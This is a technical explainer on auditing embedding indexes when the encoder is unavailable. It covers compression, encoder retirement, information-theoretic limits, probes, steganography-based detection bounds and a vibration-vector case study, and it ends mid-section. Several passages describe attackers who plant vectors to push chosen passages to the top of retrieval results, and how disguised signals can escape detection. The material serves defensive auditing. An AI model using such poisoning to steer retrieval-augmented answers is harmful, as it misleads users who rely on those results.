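# Auditing Embedding Indexes When the Encoder Is Unavailable

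## Embedding indexes and what an auditor loses without the encoder

An embedding index is a stored collection of vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Each vector represents one item, such as a passage of text, a photograph or a pixel on a satellite map. A machine-learning model called an encoder computes the vector from the item. Similar items get vectors that lie close together, so software can search the collection by meaning as well as by matching words. Search engines and recommendation systems use such indexes, as does retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches relevant passages from an index and adds them to a language model's prompt.

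People audit embedding indexes when a company buys a dataset, a regulator asks whether it contains personal data, or a security team suspects tampering. The obvious first step is to run the encoder again and compare its output with the stored vectors, but this is impossible if the provider has switched the encoder off or the owner never released it. The auditor then has to work out how much they can establish from the stored vectors alone.

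### From item to vector

An embedding, as OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* defines it, is a sequence of numbers that represents the concepts in a piece of content. The word is interchangeable with "vector" here. In mathematical terms the encoder is a function f that takes an item d and returns a vector f(d) with a fixed number of coordinates, however long or short the item is. Both current encoders in Google's *Embeddings*, the documentation for the company's Gemini API, return 3,072 coordinates by default. (An API is a service that customers call over the internet, so these customers receive vectors and never hold the model.)

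A person can read very little off a single coordinate. The useful information lies in how the vectors stand to one another, and Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, describe the usual ways to measure it: the straight-line distance between two vectors, their dot product, and their cosine similarity, which is the most common. The formula for cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

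where u · v is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates, then add up the results) and |u| is the length of u (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates). The value runs from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point the same way.

Suppose an encoder produces vectors with only three coordinates. It encodes a stored note about kittens as A = (1, 2, 2), a stored tax form as B = (4, −4, 2), and the query "cats" as Q = (2, 1, 2). The dot product of Q and A is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and both vectors have length 3, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89, an angle of 27 degrees. The dot product of Q and B is also 8 (8 − 4 + 4), but B has length 6, so the cosine is 8/18, or about 0.44, an angle of 64 degrees. Nearest-neighbour search ranks the stored vectors by their similarity to the query and returns the top few. The kitten note ranks first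 by cosine, but the two items tie by dot product. An auditor who does not know which measure the index used can therefore get a different ranking from the same vectors, unless the owner has scaled every vector to length 1, which makes the two measures agree.

### Compressed vectors

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) note in *Signed but Steerable* that vector databases rarely keep vectors at full precision. The databases instead store compressed codes, which save memory and speed up search. This kind of compression is called quantisation.

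Scalar quantisation rounds each coordinate to one of a fixed number of levels between a lower and an upper bound. Four bits allow 16 levels. If these are evenly spaced from −4 to 4, the kitten vector (1, 2, 2) is rounded to roughly (0.80, 1.87, 1.87), which is 2.6 degrees from the original.

Product quantisation cuts the vector into short pieces and stores, for each piece, the number of the closest entry in a codebook learned from data. If each piece has eight coordinates and each codebook has 256 entries, every piece is stored as one byte, so a 3,072-coordinate vector shrinks from 12,288 bytes at 32-bit precision to 384. The codes cannot be decoded without the codebook, so an auditor should ask for it along with the index.

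Binary quantisation keeps only the sign of each coordinate. In the example above, the query and the kitten note both become (+, +, +), so the 27-degree angle between them is lost.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured the damage on five text collections with two encoders:

| Storage format | Bits per coordinate | Largest angle between original and decoded vector |
|---|---|---|
| Half-precision numbers | 16 | 0.03° |
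| Scalar, 8-bit | 8 | 0.35–0.56° |
| Scalar, 4-bit | 4 | 5.8–9.6° |
| Product | 1 | 23–40° |
| Binary | 1 | 41–47° |

These angles matter because search rankings depend on small differences. In the same experiments, the correct passage's median lead over its closest competitor ranged from only 2.1 to 7.4 degrees. An auditor with a product-quantised or binary index has approximate vectors, and nobody can restore the lost detail without the source items and the encoder.

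### How an encoder becomes unavailable

Retirement by a provider is the best-documented way an encoder becomes unavailable. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 6 July 2023 that it would retire its first-generation text embedding models, and it shut down all 16 of them on 4 January 2024. Some of the 16 came as a document model with a matching query model, so a customer who used them for search depended on two encoders and lost both on the same day. Under OpenAI's current policy, some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so it is worth asking.

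The auditor should also check whether an encoder retired on one platform is still available on another. According to Google's *Gemini deprecations*, the company released text-embedding-004 on its Gemini API on 9 April 2024 and shut it down there on 14 January 2026. Yet Google Cloud's *Model versions*, which covers the separate Vertex AI platform, lists a model of the same name with a retirement date of 1 April 2027. The shared name is decent evidence that the two are the same model. An auditor who holds a few source items with their stored vectors can test this by submitting the items again and comparing the new vectors with the stored ones.

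When an embedding model is retired, users who call it see an error message. In the Google forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026), a developer with a valid key reports a "not found" error and says that neither model is still listed as available.

Companies retire their own encoders too, usually without public notice. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that engineers typically have to drop older embedding versions when they deploy new ones because infrastructure is limited.

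An encoder can also be unavailable even though no service was shut down. An owner may publish vectors but withhold the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), as the owner of one satellite-imagery encoder has done. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) can go missing when a project ends, and so can the script that prepared the items. The lost generator of a vibration dataset poses much the same problem. If a database has no label identifying its encoder, the auditor does not know which one to ask for, even though it may still be running somewhere.

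Some publishers also deliberately separate vectors from encoders. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis work with packages of text that update small offline devices. In their earlier work, embedding 950 passages on one such device, a Raspberry Pi 5, took about 29 minutes, so publishers commonly compute the vectors in advance and ship them with the text.

### The four questions of an audit

An audit of an embedding index asks about provenance, fidelity, undisclosed content and planted signals.

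An index's provenance is the encoder, version and processing steps that produced its vectors. The processing steps matter because one encoder can give the same text different vectors. Users of Google's gemini-embedding-2, for instance, are expected to begin a document for search with a title field and a text for classification with a different instruction. They can also shorten the output from 3,072 coordinates to 768. An auditor who knows only the model's name may therefore be unable to reproduce any of the vectors.

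An index has fidelity if each stored vector is the one the stated encoder produces for the stated item. It can lose fidelity without anyone intending to deceive, for example when someone upgrades the encoder halfway through building the index.

Undisclosed content is material in the source items that the index's documentation does not mention, such as personal data. A high-fidelity index can still contain it, because a vector can faithfully represent a medical record that the documentation omits. Parts of an item may also be missing from its vector. Google's service silently cuts off input beyond 8,192 tokens (words or fragments of words), so any text after that point leaves no trace for an auditor to find.

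A planted signal is a vector that someone has inserted or altered so that it carries information or has an effect that its source item does not explain. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis study an attacker who supplies harmless text with vectors chosen to push a particular passage to the top of the search results. A reviewer who reads all the text will find nothing wrong. "Hidden content" covers both undisclosed content and planted signals, but they require different evidence because an encoder working normally puts undisclosed content into the vectors, while a planted signal requires someone to tamper with them.

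### Levels of access

How well an auditor can answer these questions depends on what the auditor has. An auditor with vectors-only access has the vectors but neither the source items nor the encoder. An auditor with paired access also has the source item, or a label for it, for some or all of the vectors. A pair is a source item and the vector that the missing encoder produced for it.

An auditor with encoder query access, like an API customer, can submit new items and see the resulting vectors but cannot see the weights. Weight access lets the auditor run and inspect the encoder itself. Neither is possible when the encoder has been retired, withheld or lost, so the focus here is on what an auditor can do with vectors-only and paired access.

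Published methods of inversion, which is the reconstruction of a source item from its vector, often require more than the vectors themselves. Of the six methods that Raelijohn and colleagues compare, five need to query the encoder. The sixth, TEIA, does not, but its user must first obtain a small set of leaked pairs.

### What stops working

Without the encoder, the most direct loss is that an auditor can't recompute the vectors. To test fidelity, an auditor would run the encoder on a source item and compare the result with the stored vector. The match is seldom exact even then, because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how many items they process at once. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found differences of about one part in ten million to one part in a hundred thousand per coordinate at ordinary precision, and of up to 0.03 with a common 8-bit shortcut.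 An auditor can allow for this noise after measuring it, but measuring it requires the encoder. Of the five verification schemes they consider, three compare the vectors with the text, and all three require the encoder. The other two are no check at all and a check of the publisher's digital signature, which proves who published the package but not that its vectors match its text.

New searches also fail, because a query's vector is only comparable to the stored vectors if the same encoder produced them. Google describes the spaces of its two current encoders as incompatible and tells customers who switch to embed all their data again. The failure is easy to miss because both encoders return 3,072 coordinates by default, so search software would accept a query from the wrong one and return a ranked list with plausible-looking scores. Even a minor version change can make vectors incompatible.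 *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) tests this by embedding the same queries with versions 1 and 1.5 of two encoder families, BGE and GTE, and searching an index built with version 1.5. From the overlap between the two sets of top-ten results, it concludes that the versions are incompatible in practice.

An auditor with paired access can try to make the index searchable again by mapping a new encoder's vectors into the old encoder's space. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes this method for companies that are upgrading an encoder. The auditor takes a sample of documents whose old vectors are in the index, embeds them with a new encoder, and fits a function g that minimizes the average of |g(f_new(d)) − f_old(d)|². New queries then go through the new encoder and g before they reach the old index. The auditor needs the documents but doesn't have to run the old encoder,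 because its outputs are already stored.

How well this works is in dispute. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 95–99% of the new encoder's recall for Drift-Adapter, where recall is the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten results, but reports much lower recall in its own tests. In one typical case, the index came from MiniLM and the new encoder was bge-base. MiniLM reached a recall of 0.83 when searching its own index. Queries from bge-base, after a learned rotation into MiniLM's space, reached only 46.8% of bge-base's own recall, or about 0.41, and the best of five types of adapter reached 64%. An adapter beat the old encoder only when the two encoders were different sizes from the same model family, Qwen3-Embedding, and then by a negligible margin. This is discouraging for an auditor, who can't choose a close relative of the missing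 encoder without knowing what that encoder was.

Finally, without the encoder, the auditor can't search by example using a document from outside the index. An auditor who suspects that an index contains a certain leaked memo would normally embed a copy of the memo and look at its nearest neighbours, but only the encoder can place that copy in the index's vector space. Under paired access, the auditor can still use the stored vector of a memo known to be in the index as the query, and so find others like it.

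With vectors-only access, the auditor can still compute the similarity between any two stored vectors, and so can find near-duplicates, clusters and outliers, but has no items that show what any of them contain.

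## Theoretical limits on what vectors alone can reveal

An auditor who searches an index for medical records and finds none can't conclude that the index contains none. The encoder may have discarded the details that identify such records, in which case further analysis of the vectors won't help. Or the vectors may retain those details in a form the auditor's tools can't read, in which case better tools could find them. Information theory helps distinguish these two cases.

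### Information the encoder discards

The entropy of a property Y, written H(Y), measures how uncertain an observer is about Y before seeing any evidence. A yes/no property that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the observer sees a vector Z, a smaller uncertainty H(Y|Z) usually remains. The mutual information between Y and Z is the difference:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

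Suppose Y is a property of a source item X, the encoder computes Z from X, and the auditor computes some result T from Z. According to the data processing inequality, neither computation can add information about Y:

I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

T depends on the item only through Z, so someone who already has Z learns nothing more about Y from T. Z and T together therefore carry exactly I(Y;Z) of information about Y, and T alone can't carry more than that. The same argument applies to the encoder's own step, and it holds for every method of analysis and any amount of computing power.

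If two contracts match for their first 8,192 tokens and differ only in a bank account number near the end, Google's service gives them the same vector, apart from rounding noise, because it cuts off its input after 8,192 tokens. No analysis of that vector can reveal which account number the contract contains. A program that reconstructs text from vectors might still print an account number, but it would be a guess based on what contracts usually look like.

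Compression is a further step, so it can lose information but never add any. A binary-quantised vector with 3,072 coordinates can carry at most 3,072 bits about its source. If each token of a full-length, 8,192-token text carried just one bit, at least 5,120 of the text's 8,192 bits would be missing from the vector. At 32-bit precision the same vector takes up 98,304 bits, so counting bits no longer proves that anything is missing. An encoder that never gives two different texts the same vector has discarded nothing by this measure, even if nobody knows how to recover the text from its vector.

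### Information an auditor can use

Mutual information is a poor guide to what a real auditor will find, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader with ordinary computing power learns nothing from them.

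Their alternative, usable information, depends on a set V of predictive models that the observer is able to use. A model f in V looks at a vector z and assigns a probability f[z](y) to each possible value y of the property. Its penalty is −log f[z](y), which is small if the model gave the true value a high probability and large if it gave a low one. The remaining uncertainty, for this observer, is the lowest average penalty that any model in V can achieve:

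H_V(Y|Z) = lowest average of −log f[z](y) over all f in V

Usable information is the improvement over the best model in V that ignores the vector:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

Usable information depends on V, the set of models allowed to make predictions from the vectors. It equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible model, but can be far lower if V is smaller. Suppose an encoder gives the first two coordinates of every legal document the same sign, (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), and those of every other document opposite signs, with all four combinations equally common. The vector fully determines whether a document is legal, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear model, which adds up weighted coordinates and turns the sum into a probability, has zero usable information because it can't achieve a lower average log loss than it would by giving every document a 50%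 chance of being legal. A model that can multiply the two coordinates gets the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a property encoded in a highly nonlinear way can have high mutual information but low usable information.

Usable information also does not obey the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message makes its subject much easier to predict, although decryption adds no mutual information. It can therefore be worthwhile for an auditor to transform the vectors before analysing them. A failed search is evidence about the combination of vectors and models tried, and a different model might succeed on the same vectors.

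### What a successful probe proves

A probe is a small model that an auditor trains on labelled vectors to predict a property of the source items. Its average penalty on new data is its cross-entropy. No probe can have an expected cross-entropy below the true remaining uncertainty H(Y|Z), because the gap between the two is a relative entropy (a measure, defined below, of how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones), and relative entropy is never negative. Substituting the probe's cross-entropy for H(Y|Z) therefore gives a lower bound:

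I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's expected cross-entropy on new data)

Suppose half the documents in an index contain a person's name, and a probe that predicts this property has an expected cross-entropy of 0.6 bits. The property's entropy, H(Y), is 1 bit, so the vectors carry at least 0.4 bits about whether a document names someone. This is an average over the index. The same figure would result if the vectors fully determined the answer for 40% of the documents and carried no information about it for the other 60%.

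In practice the auditor can only estimate the cross-entropy, using a test set. If the test set has 400 items and their penalties have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the standard error is 0.025 bits, and a 95% interval for the lower bound runs from about 0.35 to 0.45 bits. The test items must also be representative of the index and must not have been used to train the probe.

Accuracy alone is a poor substitute for cross-entropy. Consider a probe that is right 90% of the time on the same balanced property. If it always assigns 90% probability to its answer, its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits and the lower bound is 0.53. If it always assigns 99%, each mistake has a loss of 6.6 bits, the cross-entropy rises to 0.68, and the bound falls to 0.32. The vectors are the same in both cases, so the auditor should correct a probe's overconfidence before relying on the bound.

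A better probe gives a tighter bound, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that researchers should prefer the best-performing probe, however complex. Others prefer simple probes because a complex one may memorise its training data. Researchers use control experiments to address this concern. The argument for the strongest probe is persuasive when an auditor wants to know whether the information is there at all, as long as the test data are new.

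A probe gives only a lower bound on the information in the vectors. If its cross-entropy on a balanced binary property is 1 bit, it shows only that the vectors carry at least zero bits about that property, which is true of any vectors. Yet *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that researchers often take poor probe performance to mean that a property is absent or unusable. The legal-document example shows that this inference can be badly wrong.

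Estimating usable information precisely can require a lot of labelled data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from N labelled vectors. For linear models with restricted weights, vectors of length at most 1 and a property measured from −1 to 1, their formula gives a margin of about 31.5/√N nats at 90% confidence (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With 10,000 labelled vectors, the margin is 0.32 nats, although usable information in this setting can't exceed 0.5 nats. With a million, the margin is 0.03 nats. These are worst-case guarantees, and a held-out test set will often give a narrower interval, but few auditors will have a million labelled vectors.

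### Why similarities don't fix meanings

An auditor who has only the vectors has no labels and so can't train a probe. The similarities between the stored vectors don't determine what any direction in the space means, so they can't replace the labels.

To see why, take an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects the whole space without stretching it. By definition QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. For any two vectors x and y,

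(Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = xᵀy = x·y

Therefore, any rotation leaves dot products unchanged. It also preserves lengths, since a vector's squared length is its dot product with itself, as well as distances and cosine similarities. In the earlier example, the kitten note was (1, 2, 2) and the query "cats" was (2, 1, 2). A quarter-turn that sends (a, b, c) to (b, −a, c) moves them to (2, −1, 2) and (1, −2, 2). Their dot product is still 8 and both lengths are still 3.

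Suppose that a high first coordinate marks medical text. After the quarter-turn, a low second coordinate marks it instead. The original and rotated encoders produce identical search rankings and similarity tables, so no method that uses only similarities can identify the medical direction, even with more vectors or computing power.

The auditor has the coordinates as well as the similarities, but the coordinates help only if the auditor knows something about how the encoder arranges them. If every rotation is equally plausible beforehand, the coordinates add no information beyond the similarities.

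A few labels can tie directions to meanings, and so can a suitable reference collection. For example, an index might have three tight clusters whose centres form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. A second index, built from similar documents with a known encoder, has three clusters at the same distances, and the auditor knows that they contain invoices, contracts and medical letters. The two triangles match in only one way, so the auditor can label all three unknown clusters without knowing the text behind any of their vectors. If the sides were all equal, six placements would fit equally well.

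The same reasoning extends to thousands of dimensions. The principal axes of a cloud of points are the direction in which it spreads most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If the spread differs from axis to axis, an auditor can match the axes of two rotated copies in order of spread. The auditor then only needs to determine which way each axis points, which is possible if the cloud is lopsided along that axis. This method fails for a perfectly round cloud, which looks the same after every rotation.

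Clouds of real text vectors are far from round, and clouds from different encoders share geometric structure. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) presents a method that uses this structure to translate vectors between encoders' spaces without any paired examples. The method requires a second encoder that the auditor can run, knowledge of the hidden documents' language, and enough resemblance between the two clouds, so it doesn't contradict the rotation argument. It is still strictly impossible for an auditor who has only similarities to find the meaning of a direction. With a good reference collection, this becomes a practical problem, which may be easy or hard.

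### When a planted signal is undetectable

Someone who plants a signal in an index may try to disguise it. The theory of steganography, the practice of hiding the existence of a message, gives exact definitions of a successful disguise.

The standard setting is a prison. Alice sends messages to Bob, and a warden reads them all and must decide whether they contain anything secret. In an audit, the messages are the stored vectors and the auditor is the warden. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two probability distributions: P_C, from which innocent messages come, and P_S, from which messages with hidden content come. He measures the difference between them by relative entropy:

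D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum runs over all possible messages x. Relative entropy is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin calls a hiding system ε-secure if D(P_C‖P_S) ≤ ε, and perfectly secure if ε = 0. The warden can do no better than guess against a perfectly secure system, regardless of computing power.

A signal can be unreadable and still fail this test. Cachin describes a scheme that keeps its message completely secret but leaves a pattern that no innocent message has, so the warden detects it every time. Encrypting a signal planted in an index therefore protects its contents but doesn't by itself conceal its existence.

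Cachin also proves that deterministic processing can't increase relative entropy. If someone alters vectors and the database then compresses them, the compression can make the alteration harder to detect but not easier. An auditor should therefore ask for the uncompressed vectors if the owner still has them.

Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, offer a definition for a warden with limited computing power. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The warden knows the hiding method, the distribution of innocent messages and the history of the conversation, and may even choose what the sender hides. The warden doesn't know the key, or whether the messages in front of them contain anything hidden. The warden's advantage is

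|Pr(warden flags altered messages) − Pr(warden flags innocent messages)|

The system is secure if every warden within fixed limits on time and number of requests has an advantage below a small fixed value. Hopper and colleagues prove that such systems exist if and only if the sender can sample innocent messages and one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

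Under Cachin's assumptions, perfect security makes detection impossible, even for a warden with unlimited time. Under the computational definition, such a warden might succeed, for example by trying every key, but no feasible amount of work is enough, so the practical result is the same for an auditor with a deadline.

Hopper and colleagues also require innocent messages to be unpredictable, since a sender with only one plausible message cannot hide a signal in it. The encoder matters most here because an auditor who has it can recompute the vectors and detect any change larger than rounding noise. Without it, the auditor has to compare each vector with a wide range of plausible ones, which leaves much more room for a planted signal.

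### How many vectors a detection test needs

A test can err by flagging an honest index (a false alarm, with probability α) or by passing an altered one (a miss, with probability β). An auditor who passes every index without looking has α = 0 and β = 1, so a test is useful only if α + β is well below 1.

Kandasamy, Bai and Fu (2023), in *Hypothesis testing and Le Cam's method*, set out the steps that limit this sum. The total variation distance TV between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The test flags the index" is such an event. It has probability α for honest vectors and 1 − β for altered ones, so 1 − β − α can't exceed TV, and hence α + β ≥ 1 − TV. Pinsker's inequality then limits TV to at most √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy in nats. Finally, relative entropy adds up over independent observations, so n independent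 vectors give nD. Together,

α + β ≥ 1 − √(nD/2)

Suppose the alteration changes the distribution by D = 0.0001 nats per vector. With n = 1,000 vectors, nD is 0.1, and the false-alarm and miss rates sum to at least 0.78. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore miss at least 73% of altered indexes. With n = 100,000, nD is 10 and the lower bound is −1.24, which is uninformative because error rates can't be negative.

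Kandasamy and colleagues also give a second bound, α + β ≥ ½e^(−nD), which stays above zero for any n. The table compares both bounds with the best possible result in a simple case, where honest values along one direction follow a bell curve and the alteration shifts the curve by 1.4% of its standard deviation (D = 0.0001).

| Vectors examined | 1 − √(nD/2) | ½e^(−nD) | Lowest achievable α + β for the shifted bell curve |
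|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | −1.24 | 0.00002 | 0.03 |

In this example, 100,000 vectors are enough for a reliable test if the attacker alters every vector. If each vector has only a 1% chance of alteration, the relative entropy per vector falls to at most 0.000001 nats. With 100,000 vectors, nD is then at most 0.1 again, and the combined error is at least 0.78.

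The vectors must also be independent, which is doubtful in a real index. Ten passages from one report have related vectors and may provide little more evidence than a single passage would. Cachin measures relative entropy in bits, so an auditor must multiply his values by 0.693 to convert them to nats before using the formula above.

### The honest distribution

The best test in the table uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed vectors under one distribution divided by their probability under the other. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* prove that this test achieves the lowest possible error and that its error rate falls exponentially as the number of vectors grows. Computing the ratio requires both distributions, so the auditor must know what honest vectors look like. Cachin's warden usually knows both distributions, and Hopper and colleagues' warden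 can draw as many innocent messages as needed. An auditor without the encoder does not know both distributions and cannot draw more honest vectors as needed.

To detect that the bell curve has shifted by 1.4% of a standard deviation, the auditor must know where the honest curve was centred. With the encoder, the auditor could have estimated that centre by embedding a large sample of similar items. Without it, the auditor can't distinguish the shifted curve from one that a slightly different honest encoder would produce.

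Suppose the auditor can't rule out that some honest encoder produces exactly the distribution found in the altered index. A test that uses only the vectors flags that distribution equally often whether it comes from an honest encoder or from tampering. If the auditor limits false alarms to 5% across all plausible honest encoders, the test therefore catches the tampering at most 5% of the time, no matter how many vectors the auditor collects.

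Without the encoder, an auditor needs another source of information about honest vectors. An older copy of the index may work if the auditor has reason to trust it and the collection hasn't changed much. If an attacker has altered only a small part of the index, the rest can act as the reference. Some published detectors rely on this to find vectors that differ from their neighbours, but if an attacker has changed the whole index in the same way, there is no untouched part for comparison.

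## Identifying where an index came from by measuring its vectors

An auditor can measure the stored vectors to narrow down which encoders might have produced an index. The simplest measurements take a few lines of code and need neither the source items nor the encoder. They are more useful for ruling out encoders than for identifying the right one, because many encoders produce vectors with the same basic properties.

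### Measurements that need only the vectors

The number of coordinates in each vector is the easiest thing to check. Of the text encoders studied in *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), eight return 768 coordinates, six return 1,024, and only one, from the Qwen3 family, returns 2,560. An index of 768-coordinate vectors can't contain full-length vectors from that Qwen3 encoder, though it could contain shortened ones. The count is also a poor guide to an encoder's size, since the three versions of gtr-t5 in the study range from 0.1 to 4.8 billion parameters and all return 768 coordinates.

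The next check is the norm, or length, of each vector. Several common encoders scale their output to length 1 (Parupudi, 2026, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*). If the norms in an index vary, it doesn't contain the unmodified output of such an encoder. If they all equal 1, either the encoder or the owner may have done the scaling. Norms a little below 1 may mean that someone dropped coordinates from the vectors and forgot to rescale them. The typical size of single coordinates is also worth checking, mainly to catch gross failures.

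The covariance spectrum describes how the variance of the vectors is distributed over directions. Parupudi measured it for 19 text encoders and summarised it as the share of total variance in the most variable coordinate. If 768 coordinates varied equally, each would have a share of 0.13%. In GPT-2, one coordinate has 41%, and the average cosine similarity between two random sentences is 0.996. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls such coordinates "rogue dimensions". An index of varied text whose variance is evenly spread is therefore unlikely to contain raw GPT-2 vectors. It could still contain GPT-2 vectors if someone removed the dominant directions, which is a known way to improve search.

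The spectrum is weaker evidence of how an encoder was trained. Encoders trained for similarity search usually spread their variance more evenly than plain language models do, but Parupudi found exceptions in both groups, E5-Mistral among the search encoders and multilingual BERT among the language models. The spectrum also depends on the source items. An index that contains only invoices will vary in fewer directions than one that covers the whole web. Rotating the vectors can hide a rogue coordinate but doesn't change the variance along the principal axes, so the auditor should measure that variance.

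Parupudi's results also affect how an auditor should search an index. On the nine encoders with concentrated variance, the best alternative to cosine similarity improved rank correlation with human labels by an average of 0.055, on a scale from −1 to 1. Nearly all of that gain came from comparing the rank order of the coordinates. On the other ten, no alternative gave more than a negligible improvement.

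Vectors may be exact duplicates because the index contains the same item twice, because two long texts match up to the encoder's cut-off, or because the software stored a placeholder whenever the encoder failed. An auditor with paired access can tell these causes apart by reading the items. If the same text appears twice with clearly different vectors, one encoder with one set of processing steps did not produce both, so someone may have changed encoders while building the index.

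Compression leaves traces even after someone converts the codes back into ordinary numbers. In 10,000 uncompressed vectors, a given coordinate should take nearly 10,000 different values. If it takes only 16, someone has rounded it to four bits. Product quantisation with a 256-entry codebook similarly limits each piece of the vector to at most 256 different patterns. Vectors without such repetition may still have been compressed, because rotating them or rescaling each one to length 1 afterwards would hide the repetition.

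### The vibration vectors with no generator

*Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (Sánchez Andreu, 2026) contains the best-documented case of this kind of identification, an audit of the paper's own first version. That version used EfficientNet-B0, a public image-recognition architecture, as its encoder. The author had trained it on short bursts of noise from gravitational-wave detectors, then applied it unchanged to vibration recordings of machine bearings run until they failed, in order to detect wear.

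The detector compared each vector z with vectors from early in the bearing's life, using the Mahalanobis distance:

S(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

where μ is the average of the early vectors and Σ is an estimate of their covariance. A high score means that a vector is unusually far from the early ones, given how much those vary.

On one run, the scores had an AUC of 0.982. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen recording from late in the bearing's life scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same architecture trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, reached only 0.652. The first version concluded that training on gravitational-wave data had taught the encoder signal shapes that also occur in machinery.

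When the author came to check this, the script that had generated the vectors was missing. The vectors, their scores and a checkpoint of the trained encoder survived, along with a second set of vectors that had no encoder label. Their norms were startling:

| Preserved vectors | Median norm | AUC on the same run |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "LIGO" (the gravitational-wave encoder) | 4.23 × 10⁻¹² | 0.9818 |
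| No encoder label | 1.64 × 10⁻¹² | 0.9812 |
| ImageNet encoder | 15.22 | 0.6520 |

Sánchez Andreu then looked for something that produces vectors this small. Copies of EfficientNet-B0 with random initial weights gave norms of around 10⁻¹². The trained checkpoint, when loaded correctly, gave norms near 7 even for blank inputs. The preserved vectors therefore looked like the output of an untrained network.

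The checkpoint file's structure may explain how this happened. The trained weights were in a nested section, and loading that section supplied weights for the whole network. Loading the outer file instead left 311 entries missing, but the software raised no error because it was set to ignore mismatches. Almost the whole network would then have kept its random starting weights. An old log recorded nearly the same fault, with 309 missing entries, and the author attributes the small difference to a change in library version.

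The tiny norms had not affected the anomaly scores. If every vector is multiplied by a constant c, then z − μ is multiplied by c and Σ by c², and these factors cancel in the formula. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on scale either, so a search engine built on these vectors would also have shown no sign of trouble. If the author's software had scaled each vector to length 1 before saving it, the original norms, which were the most revealing clue, would have been lost.

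Sánchez Andreu withdrew the claim that gravitational-wave training explained the result, but reproduced the AUC figures exactly from the saved files. A detector using ten standard statistics of the raw signal reached an AUC of 0.849 on this run, and the untrained vectors beat it. Random networks can produce vectors with useful structure, so good performance on a task is poor evidence of which weights produced an index.

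The first version also overstated the comparison with ImageNet. It reported that late-life vibrations exceeded the alarm threshold 859.5 times as often as normal ones, but that figure came from dividing 3,438 late alarms by four false ones. The two encoders also had different false-alarm rates, 0.05% and 3.5%. After the author set both rates to about 0.1%, the untrained vectors still flagged 49% of the late windows on this run, compared with 0.5% for ImageNet.

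### Why the cause is an inference

Sánchez Andreu treats the norms, the checkpoint's structure and the number of missing entries as direct observations, but calls the claim that a faulty load produced these vectors a "forensic inference", because the original script is gone. The old log shows that such a fault happened at least once, but doesn't prove that it happened in the run that produced these vectors. Sánchez Andreu also can't rule out that an undocumented step changed the vectors afterwards.

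The inference is still strong. An alternative explanation would require that the correct encoder ran and that a later step shrank its output by about twelve orders of magnitude, to just the scale an untrained network produces. The audit's practical weakness is that the weights are private, so outsiders can check the calculations on the saved vectors but not the tests that used the checkpoint.

This audit needed more than the vectors. They were enough to notice the norms, but linking the norms to an untrained network required knowing the architecture, and ruling out the trained encoder required its checkpoint. An auditor who knows only that an index came from a public architecture can still test whether its vectors match an untrained network, because creating a network with random weights doesn't require the trained weights.

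The documentation alone was enough to reject any claim that the vectors captured how the signal changed within each short window of vibration, whichever weights produced them. According to the documented processing steps, the software turned each window into 129 frequency measurements at a single moment, then stretched them into a square image. The stretching couldn't add information about changes within the window.

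### When the embedding path can be rebuilt

*Auditing Representation-Induced Geometry in Acoustic-Emission Fracture Transients* (Sanchez-Andreu, 2026), by the same author, audited a related study whose embedding path had survived. The data were bursts of sound from two granite-fracture experiments, and the encoder, called Aether, had again learned from gravitational-wave noise. The study put each experiment's vectors in time order, scaled them to length 1 and added up the angles between successive vectors. The total was 1.41 times as large for one experiment as for the other, and the original paper attributed the difference to what Aether had learned.

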